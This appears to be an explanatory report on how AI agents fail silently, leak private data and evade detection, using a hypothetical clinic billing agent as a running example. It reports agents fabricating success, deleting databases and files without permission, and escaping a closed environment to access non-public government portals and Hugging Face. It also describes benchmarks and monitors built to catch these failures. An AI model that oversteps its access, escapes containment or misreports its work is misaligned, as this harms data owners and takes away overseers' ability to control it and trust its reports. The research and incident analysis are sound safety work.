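If the agent later checks its message to the insurer, it will probably compare it with the patient details in its notes. The two will agree, because both come from step 6. To find the mistake, the agent would have to use information the mistake has not affected, such as the date of birth on the original invoice.

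Zhao and colleagues describe a similar error in a programming task. An agent had to build a website inside a repository, a folder in which the program Git tracks changes. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command didn't move the agent and displayed no message, so the agent assumed it had worked. It then built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work in Git.

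That gap was unusually long, but a delay was typical. By step 7, the decisive error had occurred in half of the failed runs, and by about step 12, half had passed the point after which the agent never recovered. The first visible sign of trouble typically came at around step 16. People identified these points after seeing the whole run, so a supervisor watching live would have found them much harder to spot.

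Zhao and colleagues tested whether another model could detect, from only the first part of a run, that the agent was already past recovery. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18% of the lost runs when given just the name of the task, and 29% when also given the main requirements. It rarely raised an alarm before the run was lost. A monitor at the clinic would likewise need the rule that the date of birth has to match, since nothing in the agent's behaviour at step 6 looks odd.

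Agents recover from many errors that they can see. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and overcame it. Visible error signals were about as common in failed runs as in successful ones, but before the point of no recovery, agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. When an error is silent, the agent has no signal to respond to.

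These models date from 2025, and newer ones may recover more often. But a larger share of errors could trigger no warning in office work than in programming, since a billing system may accept a bill for the wrong patient as long as that patient exists.

*TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, found related weaknesses in other kinds of work, including conversations with users and tasks in a simulated household. It analysed around 10,000 trajectories from seven models on four benchmarks and divided failures into three types: poor actions or plans, poor monitoring of progress, and poor evaluation of the outcome. The clinic's agent had all three problems, since it matched patients by name alone, missed the mistake for 34 steps and then reported success. Some failure patterns recurred across benchmarks and model families, which suggests that changing the model would not be enough to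 remove them.

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, separates system-level from task-level errors in agents that search for information over many steps. It argues that tests that score only the final result miss much of what goes wrong along the way. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 earlier papers and found that adding more software around the model does not consistently make it more reliable.

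### Honest and misleading reports of success

The clinic's agent reports success at step 40 because its record contains no sign of failure. It sent the message, filed the correction and received no error from any tool. The report is false, but it is honest in the sense that it matches the information the agent had, regardless of the agent's motives. A misleading report leaves out or contradicts some of that information, such as a failed test.

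A reviewer may catch a misleading report by comparing it with the log. If the agent reports honestly but is wrong, its report will agree with the log, so the reviewer has to check it against a source outside the log, such as the original invoice or the patient.

Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, meaning they claimed results or completion and backed the claim with false evidence. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery, so it usually concealed an existing failure rather than causing one. A claim of success therefore deserves more suspicion when it follows a long series of failed repairs.

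Some reports are hard to classify as honest or dishonest. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher asked Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset the email setup on its own machine and claimed the secret was gone. Its owner later found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. Whether Ash's claim was honest depends on whether its record showed that the reset would affect only its own machine.

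### Two cases of deleted data

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database, although he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database and called this unacceptable. The other details come mainly from Lemkin's posts. He wrote that the agent told him the data could not be restored, but that he later restored it. False information about a failure can make the damage worse, because an owner who believes it may give up on data that still exists.

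Similar complaints followed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, wrote that the model had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. The developer Bruno Lemos said it had deleted the entire production database that his live service depended on. A third user lost files but had backups. The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026) cautioned that these posts were not statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault, because many other things can affect how an AI system behaves.

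OpenAI then confirmed part of this, according to HotNews.ro's *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor*, a Romanian article based on reporting by The Register. The company said GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files without permission in rare cases. Its investigation found that these users had usually given the agent full access to their computer and were running it without a sandbox, a barrier that keeps a program away from the rest of the system.

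A setting called $HOME tells programs where to find the user's personal folder, or home directory. OpenAI also said that the model tried to point this setting to a temporary folder and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. This fits Shumer's account of losing his home directory, but it does not obviously explain how Lemos lost a database.

OpenAI had described related behaviour before the release in the model's system card, a report on how a company tested a model and what it found. In *大模型安全拉响警报*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, 李 (2026) describes a case in which a user asked Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated by software) named 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them and, without asking the user, deleted machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, stopping the work running on them. It acknowledged only afterwards that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost.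 OpenAI also warned in the card that the model could be deceptive when reporting its results to users.

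## What counts as a privacy violation by an agent, and where in the task does it occur?

At step 15, the clinic's agent sent Patient B's diagnosis to an insurer while working on Patient A's invoice. The diagnosis was accurate, and the agent had permission to read it and to send email. Clinics routinely send diagnoses to insurers. A definition of privacy has to cover more than secrecy to explain what went wrong.

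### Contextual integrity

Researchers who test agents for privacy failures often use contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, settings such as hospitals and workplaces have their own norms for sharing information, and a privacy violation occurs when information flows against those norms. A patient expects a doctor to discuss a diagnosis with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

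Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in Action*, describe each flow of information with five parameters. The table applies them to the clinic.

| Parameter | Meaning | Flow the task needed | Flow at step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Where the information comes from | The clinic | The clinic |
| Recipient | Who receives it | Patient A's insurer | Patient A's insurer |
| Subject | Whom it is about | Patient A | Patient B |
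| Type | What kind of information it is | Diagnosis | Diagnosis |
| Terms of transmission | The conditions for sharing it | The insurer needs it to settle Patient A's invoice | The insurer has no invoice that requires it |

The agent sent the invoice to the right insurer, but the message also included Patient B's diagnosis, which that insurer should not have received. Even if the same company insured both patients, the clinic would have broken the terms of transmission, because no claim by Patient B required the disclosure.

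*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy research on agents, also counts the disclosure of accurate data as a violation if the data goes to the wrong recipient, serves the wrong purpose or is shared without the subject's consent. A simple ban on sending diagnoses would have prevented step 15, but it would also have stopped the clinic from settling Patient A's invoice.

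### How a violation differs from an intrusion or memorised data

The agent at the clinic used its own account and stayed within its permissions, so a tool that looks for unauthorised logins would have raised no alarm. This differs from a security intrusion, in which someone gains access to a system without permission.

Attackers can also make an agent disclose data, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that it reads. But an agent may disclose data without such instructions. *GapLeak* (2026) tested web forms with a field for a detail that the agent can find only in a source it has no authority to use, and reports an average unauthorised disclosure rate of about 37%.

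Lahjouji and Colaco note that earlier privacy research on chatbots dealt mainly with memorised training data. For example, a model might see someone's address during training and later repeat it to a stranger. The clinic's agent, however, had just read the diagnosis in the patient records, so a model whose training data contained no personal information could have made the same disclosure.

### Where the information travels

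A person who checks an agent's work may read only its final answer. Personal information can also travel through internal channels, which are the places other than the final answer where an agent's data goes:

- **Tool arguments** are the details an agent passes to a tool, such as the text of an email or the terms of a search. Patient B's diagnosis left the clinic this way.
- **Messages between agents** carry instructions and background. If the billing agent had asked a second agent to contact the insurer, it might have forwarded Patient B's whole record.
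- **Memory** can bring a diagnosis back when the agent works on another patient's account.
- **Logs** sometimes include the agent's reasoning, and engineers at the clinic or the vendor may be able to read them.

An email to an insurer leaves the organisation, and it is called an "internal" channel only because the final answer does not show it. At step 40 the agent reported success and mentioned no diagnosis, so a privacy check of that report would have found nothing.

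The clinic needs a detailed log to investigate step 15, but a log that includes the full email stores another copy of Patient B's diagnosis.

### AgentLeak: how much does a check of the final output miss?

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured leaks in 1,000 invented scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contained 29 sensitive fields, such as names, diagnoses and account numbers, but the task required only three of them. Each of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did each task once as a single agent and once as a pair, in which a coordinator delegated work to a second agent.

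After the researchers excluded incomplete runs, they had 4,979 traces. They counted a leak if a sensitive field that the task did not require appeared in the final output, in messages between the agents or in shared memory. The paired agents produced these results:

| Result | Share of all traces |
|---|---|
| The final output leaked | 27.2% |
| The final output was clean, but messages or memory leaked | 41.7% |
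| No leak detected | 31.1% |

An output-only audit would miss about 60% of the leaking traces in El Yagoubi and colleagues' study, and about 72% of those in the healthcare scenarios. They write that such audits miss "41.7% of violations", but that figure is 2,076 of all 4,979 traces, including those with no leak. Only 68.9% of traces leaked anywhere, and 41.7 / 68.9 is about 60%.

Auditing only final outputs can be even less informative when a model's answers leak less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in only 3.3% of final outputs, the lowest rate of the five models, but in another 24.8% of traces it leaked through internal channels alone. An auditor who read only its answers would have missed almost nine in ten of its leaking traces.

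Single agents leaked in 43.2% of final outputs, against 27.2% for the pairs, so the pairs would look safer to anyone who read only the answers. The researchers suggest that the coordinator's more structured instructions may partly explain the lower rate.

They also examined tool arguments and logs in a sample of 100 scenarios per model. Agents passed unnecessary sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. Logs contained such data even more often, partly because they included reasoning about information that the agent decided not to send.

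The rates depend heavily on the set-up. Messages between agents leaked private data in 69.3% of the main scenarios without an attack. That is about the same as the rate across all the main scenarios, half of which included an attack, although El Yagoubi and colleagues partly blame attacks for the high leakage in these messages. In a separate test of four popular agent frameworks, also without attacks, the rate was only 28% to 35%.

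Internal channels leaked more than final outputs for all five models in the main experiment, but the reverse was true in a smaller set of scenarios designed to test defences, where 48% of final outputs and 31% of internal channels leaked. In those scenarios, filtering the final output cut its leak rate to 1% but left the internal rate unchanged. This result is easier to generalise than the leak rates because a filter cannot remove data from a channel it does not inspect.

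### Does an internal leak harm anyone?

If both agents belong to the clinic and no person reads their messages, a diagnosis shared unnecessarily between them may never harm the patient. El Yagoubi and colleagues accept this and distinguish three levels of seriousness. The first is a policy violation, where an agent shares more than the task requires. The second is a higher risk of later disclosure, which the extra copy may create, for instance if someone gains access to the memory or the logs. The third is an actual breach, where the information reaches an unauthorised party.

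AgentLeak mainly measures policy violations, so its 68.9% is not the share of runs in which a stranger learned a secret. Those traces are not all equivalent to step 15, where an outside company received the diagnosis.

The weaker kind of violation still matters if the clinic can easily avoid it. To test whether such violations are easy to avoid, the researchers built a filter that removed unnecessary fields from messages and memory. In 120 scenarios, the filter reduced internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of tasks the agents completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, so most tasks evidently did not need the extra data.

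Some did, however. When agents were stopped from sharing any sensitive data in another 50 scenarios, task success fell to between 35% and 65%. A billing agent, for example, cannot do its job if it is never allowed to tell another agent which patient an invoice is for.

### Harmless disclosures that reveal something together

Suppose the clinic's agent confirms to Patient B's employer that the patient had an appointment on Tuesday morning. In a later task, it publishes a timetable that reserves Tuesday mornings for cancer treatment. The employer can infer from the two disclosures that Patient B is being treated for cancer, though neither reveals this on its own.

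Lahjouji and Colaco call this compositional leakage, where two or more disclosures that each follow the rules together reveal something that none of them reveals alone. One agent can cause it over several steps, or several agents can cause it without seeing each other's work. If a scheduling agent wrote to the employer and a website agent published the timetable, neither would have enough information to recognise the problem.

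AgentLeak would not count this case, because it looks for particular sensitive fields in each channel. A rule that checks one message at a time would miss it too. To prevent the disclosure, the clinic would have to track what each recipient already knows, including anything on the clinic's public website. Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where it may go, even after the agent has combined it with other data.

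### AgentCIScope: do newer agents do better?

The models in AgentLeak are now old. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on AgentCIScope, a set of 936 office tasks in working imitations of services such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. They combined eight models with four harnesses to make twelve agents.

In one task, a recruiting coordinator asked an agent using GPT-6 Astra to write an email to an engineering manager about the progress of several job applicants. The agent completed the task and wrote to the correct person, but it included a note it had found about one applicant's criminal record. The manager had a right to know how far the applicant had got, but not to see the background check.

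Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness disclosed at least one protected item to a prohibited recipient in 32.5% of tasks, compared with 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's harness. Every agent completed more than 93% of the tasks, so a high completion rate did not mean that an agent protected private information. The harness also affected leakage. Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw.

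Over five runs of each task, Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in 46.0% of tasks, so a single run without a leak is only limited evidence that the agent won't leak when it repeats the task.

These rates don't reflect everyday use, because Guo and colleagues worded the instructions to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a complete and self-contained briefing. They also kept only tasks on which another agent, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. The differences between agents are therefore more informative than the rates.

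Agents also leaked some types of information more than others. On average, they leaked 84.7% of protected personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details, but only 29.4% of US Social Security numbers and 17.1% of credit card details. This suggests that they are better at protecting information that looks sensitive in any setting than information whose sensitivity depends on who receives it. A clinic that tested its agent only with card numbers would therefore underestimate how much other information the agent leaks.

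For most agents, the share of protected items leaked differed by less than 5% between the shortest fifth of runs and the longest fifth. Guo and colleagues conclude that leakage depends more on how an agent decides what to include than on how long it has been working. If so, keeping tasks short will not by itself prevent violations, although it reduces the chance of an earlier error such as the wrong match at step 6.

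### Recognising private information and disclosing it anyway

In *Privacy in Action*, Wang and colleagues found that failure to recognize information as private explains few of an agent's disclosures. They used PrivacyLens, an existing collection of 493 scenarios in which an agent has already gathered information and must write the final message. The model classified private information as sensitive 98.0% of the time when asked directly, but disclosed it in 33.1% of cases when writing the final message, despite an instruction to respect privacy.

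In the failed cases, the model's written reasoning was mostly about finishing the task and rarely mentioned privacy. A direct question focuses the model on whether a fact is sensitive, while a request for an email focuses it on what the email should contain.

*Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) supports this explanation with measurements of the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. The researchers could tell from these measurements whether a disclosure would be appropriate, yet the model disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 scenarios. The model may not have used the difference between appropriate and inappropriate disclosures when it responded, because information that researchers find in a model's internal activity sometimes has little effect on its behaviour.

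Labelling a document as confidential may not help much either. In *PrivacyPeek* (2026), only three of ten agents had a lower leakage rate in cases with an explicit confidentiality marker. This is weak evidence, because just 44 of the 1,182 cases had such a marker.

Wang and colleagues also built PrivacyLens-Live, in which an agent has to find the information itself in Gmail and the note-taking service Notion. OpenAI's o3 model leaked in 17.4% of the original scenarios and 26.3% of the live ones. When the request came from another agent, the rate was 24.3%. Some live searches failed or returned irrelevant material, and an agent sometimes found a confidential document but missed the public one it needed. A test that gives the agent a neat set of search results can therefore underestimate leakage.

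Wang and colleagues then made the judgement part of the task with a prompt called PrivacyChecker, which requires the model to list each flow of information using the five parameters and decide whether it is appropriate before writing the message. In the original scenarios, this reduced GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3%. DeepSeek-R1 still leaked in 36 cases with the prompt. In 18 of them it had wrongly judged the flow acceptable, but in 11 it had correctly judged it inappropriate and disclosed the information anyway.

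### AgentPrivArena: a separate auditor

In *AgentPrivArena*, Wang and Zhang (2026) had a second model make the judgement and allowed it to stop a message. They converted 389 PrivacyLens scenarios into tasks on real email, chat and calendar software running on an isolated network. Without any protection, agents using five models disclosed a protected fact in 46.8% of tasks on average. A general instruction to protect privacy reduced this only to 43.0%.

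After the agent reads records, the auditor adds the information flows it finds in them to an inventory, again using the five parameters. Before the agent sends or publishes anything, the auditor compares the draft with the inventory. It can let each item pass, require a vaguer version or block it.

The auditor cut the average leak rate to 17.8% when it used contextual integrity as its rule. Average helpfulness fell only from 2.60 to 2.59 out of 3, but the system used about twice as many tokens. Enforcing the rule mattered more than its wording. Wang and Zhang tested three privacy rules on four of the models, and leakage averaged 40.7% when the rules were only instructions and 21.7% when the auditor enforced them.

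Contextual integrity also worked better than a rule against identifying other people, which left leakage at 26.5%. In one task, an agent replied to its user's father in a shared chat channel and began with "Dad". The auditor asked for a new draft because the greeting, which would have been fine in a private message, revealed the family relationship to everyone in the channel.

The main weakness is the inventory, since the auditor can judge only the flows it has listed. Wang and Zhang report that 47.7% of protected facts never entered the inventory. The agent had never read more than half of these, so they posed little danger. The auditor missed 29.5% of the protected facts that the agent did read, which is the more useful figure.

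The auditor can also be too strict. In another task, a colleague asked in a public channel about a patient's appointment. The auditor rejected a draft that mentioned follow-up care, then one that gave only the date. The agent then replied that it could not share any details there. That reply protected the patient's privacy but received the lowest score for helpfulness.

At the clinic, such an auditor might have approved the message at step 15. If it relied on the agent's notes, its inventory would have described Patient B's diagnosis as information an insurer needed to settle Patient B's invoice. That flow would be appropriate if the match were right, so the auditor, like the agent, would have had to check the match against the original invoice.

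### Who decides what counts as a leak?

AgentLeak, AgentCIScope and AgentPrivArena all use language models to judge whether an agent has leaked something. These judges could make the same mistakes as the agents, but human checks suggest they usually recognise a disclosure. An expert confirmed 94 of 100 leaks detected by the AgentLeak system. In a sample of 50 AgentCIScope tasks, human annotations agreed with the judge on 92%.

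AgentPrivArena has no such human check yet. It counts a leak when at least two of three judges find one, but the judges agreed least often in the condition with the best result, where the auditor used contextual integrity. The fall from 46.8% to 17.8% is large enough that the auditor probably helps, though exactly how much is uncertain.

A judge also needs a correct list of what the agent should have kept private. AgentPrivArena takes its list from PrivacyLens, where a small language model from early 2024 picked out the sensitive facts. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) points out that these facts often include exactly what the recipient asked for. Some of the leaks in AgentPrivArena may therefore be reasonable answers, but others may still be violations, because asking for information does not give the recipient a right to it. An insurer could ask for Patient B's entire medical history without having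 a good reason to receive it.

People disagree about these norms as well. In the AgentCIScope sample, a human annotator accepted 94.3% of the 157 items that the benchmark treated as protected, but thought that hotel staff could properly receive some of a guest's preferences and that a scholarship committee might need detailed academic records. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their invented scenarios cannot capture all the ambiguity and personal expectations of real life. For example, a patient may be happy for an insurer to see one diagnosis but not another, and the agent will know this only if someone has recorded it.

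## Why can a privacy violation go unnoticed for months?

Researchers who test agents can find leaks because they list the protected facts in advance and search for them. The clinic has no such list, so it will learn that its agent sent Patient B's diagnosis to the wrong insurer only if somebody notices and tells it. The time between a violation and a responsible person learning of it, called the detection lag, can last months when an agent works unsupervised.

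### Causes of detection lag

A disclosure can go unnoticed because it doesn't stop any service from working, whereas an owner soon finds out if an agent deletes a live database. After step 15, the clinic still has Patient B's record and its billing system works as before.

Patient B doesn't see the email because it goes only to the insurer. The patient may find out much later, perhaps when the insurer asks about the illness, and would then have to work out where the insurer got the information. The insurer's staff can see the email, but they handle diagnoses all day and may file this one without checking the date of birth against the invoice.

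The access also looks authorised, because the agent stayed within its permissions, and the task appears to succeed. Managers tend to investigate failures and complaints, and at step 40 the clinic has had neither. Reading the agent's final reports more carefully would not help much, since checking only final outputs missed about 60% of the leaking runs in AgentLeak.

The clinic's log contains the message, but somebody has to find it. If the agent completes 200 tasks a day, each with 40 steps, it adds 240,000 steps to the log in a 30-day month. A clerk who spent ten seconds on each step would need 667 hours to read them all, about a month of full-time work for four people, and ten seconds is too short to compare a diagnosis with the original invoice. If Patient B complained, the same clerk could search for the name and find the message within minutes. The log is therefore far more useful to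 someone who already has a clue, which a silent disclosure does not provide.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a non-public part of an Australian government website, and nobody at OpenAI or in the government noticed at the time. Services Australia runs the site, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures about the country's national health insurance scheme.

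The agent used an experimental model that OpenAI was training and evaluating internally, without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's account. OpenAI had asked the agent to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent was supposed to use published statistics but had difficulty finding them. It then discovered a way into the non-public part of the service, where it read internal files and source code while still looking for the figures.

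In November, the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to establish the following dates, all in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal at around 4–5 am | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
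| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the vulnerability exists | 88 |

OpenAI notified Services Australia 83 days after the access. It took up to 54 days to detect the access and at least 29 more to notify the agency. The security team may have documented the incident before 12 August, in which case OpenAI detected the access sooner and took longer to report it.

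Some published accounts give other dates. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, puts the access on 18 June because it was still 18 June in the United States. The date of discovery is harder to settle. OpenAI gives mid-August, which roughly matches the released documents, but TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* gives both July and mid-August. July may refer to the start of the wider review that found the incident. If OpenAI did know in July, it waited at least 41 days before telling the agency.

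Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. However, the delay did not produce a reliable account. OpenAI wrote in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys, but in a statement later that month it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that believes its credentials are safe has less reason to change them. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people early, even with partial information.

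OpenAI also sent the email to an address for security tips from the public. Staff check that inbox only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. The message arrived at 2:42 am on 10 September, but the cybersecurity team did not see it until 2:12 pm the next day. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity bodies did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email. An organisation that detects a violation can therefore leave other responsible people unaware of it for weeks.

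No leak of personal data has been proven in this case. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the model accessed individual patient records. News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that Australian officials described the portal as holding only aggregate statistics, separate from the systems that handle individual claims. Their description makes OpenAI's conclusion more plausible but does not independently confirm it.

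The case shows that an agent can enter a system without permission and that both its developer and the system's owner can miss the intrusion for weeks. The same could happen with a system that holds patient records, though its owner might watch it more closely than they would a site for publishing statistics.

### Who can recognise a violation?

OpenAI had the record of what its agent did, but it was up to Services Australia to decide who could see its files. A developer that searches its own logs may find an action without knowing whether the site's owner allowed it.

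According to OpenAI's statement, its agents found an exposed access key, used it to query a state health reporting system in Victoria, Australia, and retrieved settings and aggregate survey results. OpenAI says it is unclear how accessible this information should have been, because that depends on the agency's policies. In another case, agents tried and failed to get past the access controls of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The statistics they did download appear to have been public.

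The agencies, by contrast, knew their own rules but didn't know that an AI agent had visited. In the Medicare case, the agent used the portal's public reporting interface and did not need an account, so its requests arrived by the same route as those of ordinary visitors. Someone had to compare the developer's record with the agency's rules to recognise a violation, and nobody could do that until OpenAI got in touch.

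The same gap exists between the clinic and the insurer. The clinic's log shows that the agent sent a diagnosis, and the insurer has the invoice that would reveal the wrong date of birth. Either could discover the mistake by comparing the log with the invoice, but neither has a reason to.

### OpenAI's search of its logs

OpenAI found the Medicare access by reviewing its earlier training and evaluation runs, not through routine monitoring. It began the review after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, in July. Hugging Face had noticed that attack, and the review it prompted uncovered the less visible incidents.

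According to Information Age, OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data using its own AI models and around 7,000 dedicated GPUs, the chips that run them. The review costs more than $500,000 a day, or more than $15 million over 30 days.

OpenAI is working back through the records month by month, looking for unauthorised access to websites and changes to them, actions involving passwords, and sensitive credentials, according to a blog post quoted in The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. The article reports that one person reading without a break would need 66 million years to get through all the data. If the records are plain text, that implies a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute.

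AI models can read the runs fast enough, but people still have to deal with what the models find. The review covers billions of runs, and if a model wrongly flagged only one in 100,000, every billion runs would produce 10,000 false alarms. Stricter criteria for flagging runs would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real violations.

OpenAI is reviewing activity as far back as November 2025, so some detection lags could be much longer than 54 days. An incident from November 2025 that the review finds in October 2026 would have gone undetected for at least ten months.

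The same search has already found a case that went undetected for longer than the Medicare portal case. In June, OpenAI's agents accessed historical, non-public bushfire data on a New South Wales government website. OpenAI discovered this on 29 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relies on Guardian reporting. The access therefore went undetected for at least 91 days. OpenAI told the state government after a 48-hour review, so it had greatly shortened the delay in giving notice but not the time it took to find the incident.

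By early October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about activity by its agents. The company says it prefers to notify an organisation when an agent's activity reveals a possible weakness, even if the information may have been public, so the number is not a count of confirmed breaches. It could rise as the search continues.

Services Australia had gone 83 days without finding the Medicare breach. At the inquiry, Kwon agreed that it might not have been discovered if OpenAI had not emailed the agency.

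### The 53 user images

The review also found that OpenAI's agents had posted images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. The company announced 53 such instances on 25 September 2026. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet*, users uploaded the images to ChatGPT, OpenAI included them in its data for training and evaluation, and agents in its research environment sent them to the outside sites while carrying out tasks. No outsider had broken in, and OpenAI did not know about the posts at the time.

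The sites did not list the links publicly, but anyone with a link might have been able to open it. The hosting companies had removed most of the images by the time of the announcement. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not an appropriate use of the data.

OpenAI did not disclose when the agents posted the images, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long the posts went undetected. It also declined to say whether the images showed real people. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026), it is unclear whether the figure of 53 refers to images or to users, who may each have uploaded several.

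OpenAI says the users had agreed to let it train models on their data. Consumer ChatGPT users can opt out, so some of them may have agreed only by leaving a setting unchanged. Permission to train a model on a photograph does not include permission to post the photograph on another company's website. In terms of contextual integrity, the agents sent the images to a new recipient under conditions the users had not accepted.

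### Could OpenAI have told the users?

PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "our technical approach and privacy policy" prevented it from "reassociating" the images with the people who had provided them.

That wording combines two obstacles. A company may be technically unable to find an image's owner, for example because it has deleted every link between the image and an account, or its privacy policy may forbid it to look even if it could. OpenAI has not explained how much each contributed, and no outside investigator has published a check of the claim. We therefore know that OpenAI said it could not identify the users, but not whether this was technically impossible.

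OpenAI also declined to explain how it knew that the images came from users. Its refusal does not contradict its claim, because a company can label a collection of images as user uploads without recording who uploaded each one.

Before OpenAI uses such images, it removes names, contact details and metadata, the information attached to a file, such as a photograph's time and location. This protects users' identities from engineers, agents and intruders, but after a leak it can also prevent the company from warning the people affected.

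Anonymisation may not protect the person in the picture, either. Removing the name attached to a photograph leaves any face, house number or prescription label visible, so a stranger might recognise someone the company cannot identify.

Alternatively, a company could replace each user's identity with a code and store the key separately, with a small team that may use it only after a leak. The company could then notify people, but an intruder who obtained the key could identify everyone in the collection. The company would also have to resist using the key for other purposes.

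A public announcement does not carry that risk, but it helps only if users can work out whether it concerns them. OpenAI's announcement gave neither dates nor descriptions of the images, so users who had uploaded photographs to ChatGPT could not tell whether theirs were among the 53. The company could perhaps let users submit a copy of an image and check it against the 53, without needing to know in advance who owned each one.

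The message at step 15 contains Patient B's name, so the clinic would not face this problem there. But if the clinic removed names from its agent's logs to protect patients, it might later discover that a diagnosis had gone to the wrong insurer and not know which patient to tell.

### Why the GDPR's 72-hour period does not help before discovery

Under Article 33 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that decides why and how personal data is used must report a data breach to the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours. Accidental disclosures count as breaches. The organisation need not report a breach that is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires it to tell the people affected without undue delay as well.

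The 72 hours begin when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, not when the breach happens. Suppose the clinic is in the EU and its agent sends Patient B's diagnosis to the insurer on 2 March. If the clinic first learns of this from a complaint on 2 September, it has until 5 September to notify the regulator. The clinic can meet the deadline even though the insurer has had the diagnosis for six months.

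The Medicare case illustrates the same point, although the GDPR did not govern an Australian statistics portal and OpenAI found no access to personal data. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have expired on 15 August, 26 days before the email of 10 September. It would have shortened the 29-day delay, but not the 54 days before it.

It makes sense to start the period at awareness, since nobody can report a breach they don't know about. The GDPR also lets an organisation provide information in phases, so it can report a breach before it fully understands it. But a reporting deadline alone gives an organisation little reason to look for breaches. If the clinic never read its agent's logs, it could go years without missing a deadline. Any pressure to look has to come from other duties, such as the GDPR's separate requirement for security measures that suit the risk.

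### Did the retrospective review work?

OpenAI's review found violations that nobody else had noticed. Services Australia was able to investigate and begin fixing its portal, the hosting companies removed most of the user images, and more than 100 organisations received information they could act on. Detailed logs and a thorough search afterwards can arguably make up for the lack of a person watching at the time.

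A review can also provide some reassurance. Anthropic examined hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face incident and found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. But such a result is only as reliable as the search, which outsiders cannot easily check.

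Few deployers could do what OpenAI did. A clinic does not have 7,000 GPUs, and it may not have the logs. Deleting them after 30 days would reduce the amount of medical data it stored, but would leave it with nothing to search when a complaint arrived on day 54. Even if it kept the logs, a search for suspicious actions involving passwords and credentials would miss an ordinary email to an insurer.

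Monitoring agents while they work could help people notice violations sooner. OpenAI now has software that checks for unusual patterns in a model's internal activity, other models that examine its reasoning and tool use, and agents that can investigate a full transcript. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September this system flagged a model that had reached the live internet within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

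OpenAI also replayed its records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system. In that test, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their closed environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The company says its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare access too.

These are OpenAI's own figures, and the replay used an incident the company had already studied. The monitor's task was also easier than it would be at the clinic, because any connection to the live internet from a closed research environment is a sign of trouble. The clinic's agent has to email insurers every day, so a monitor there would need to know which patient each diagnosis belonged to.

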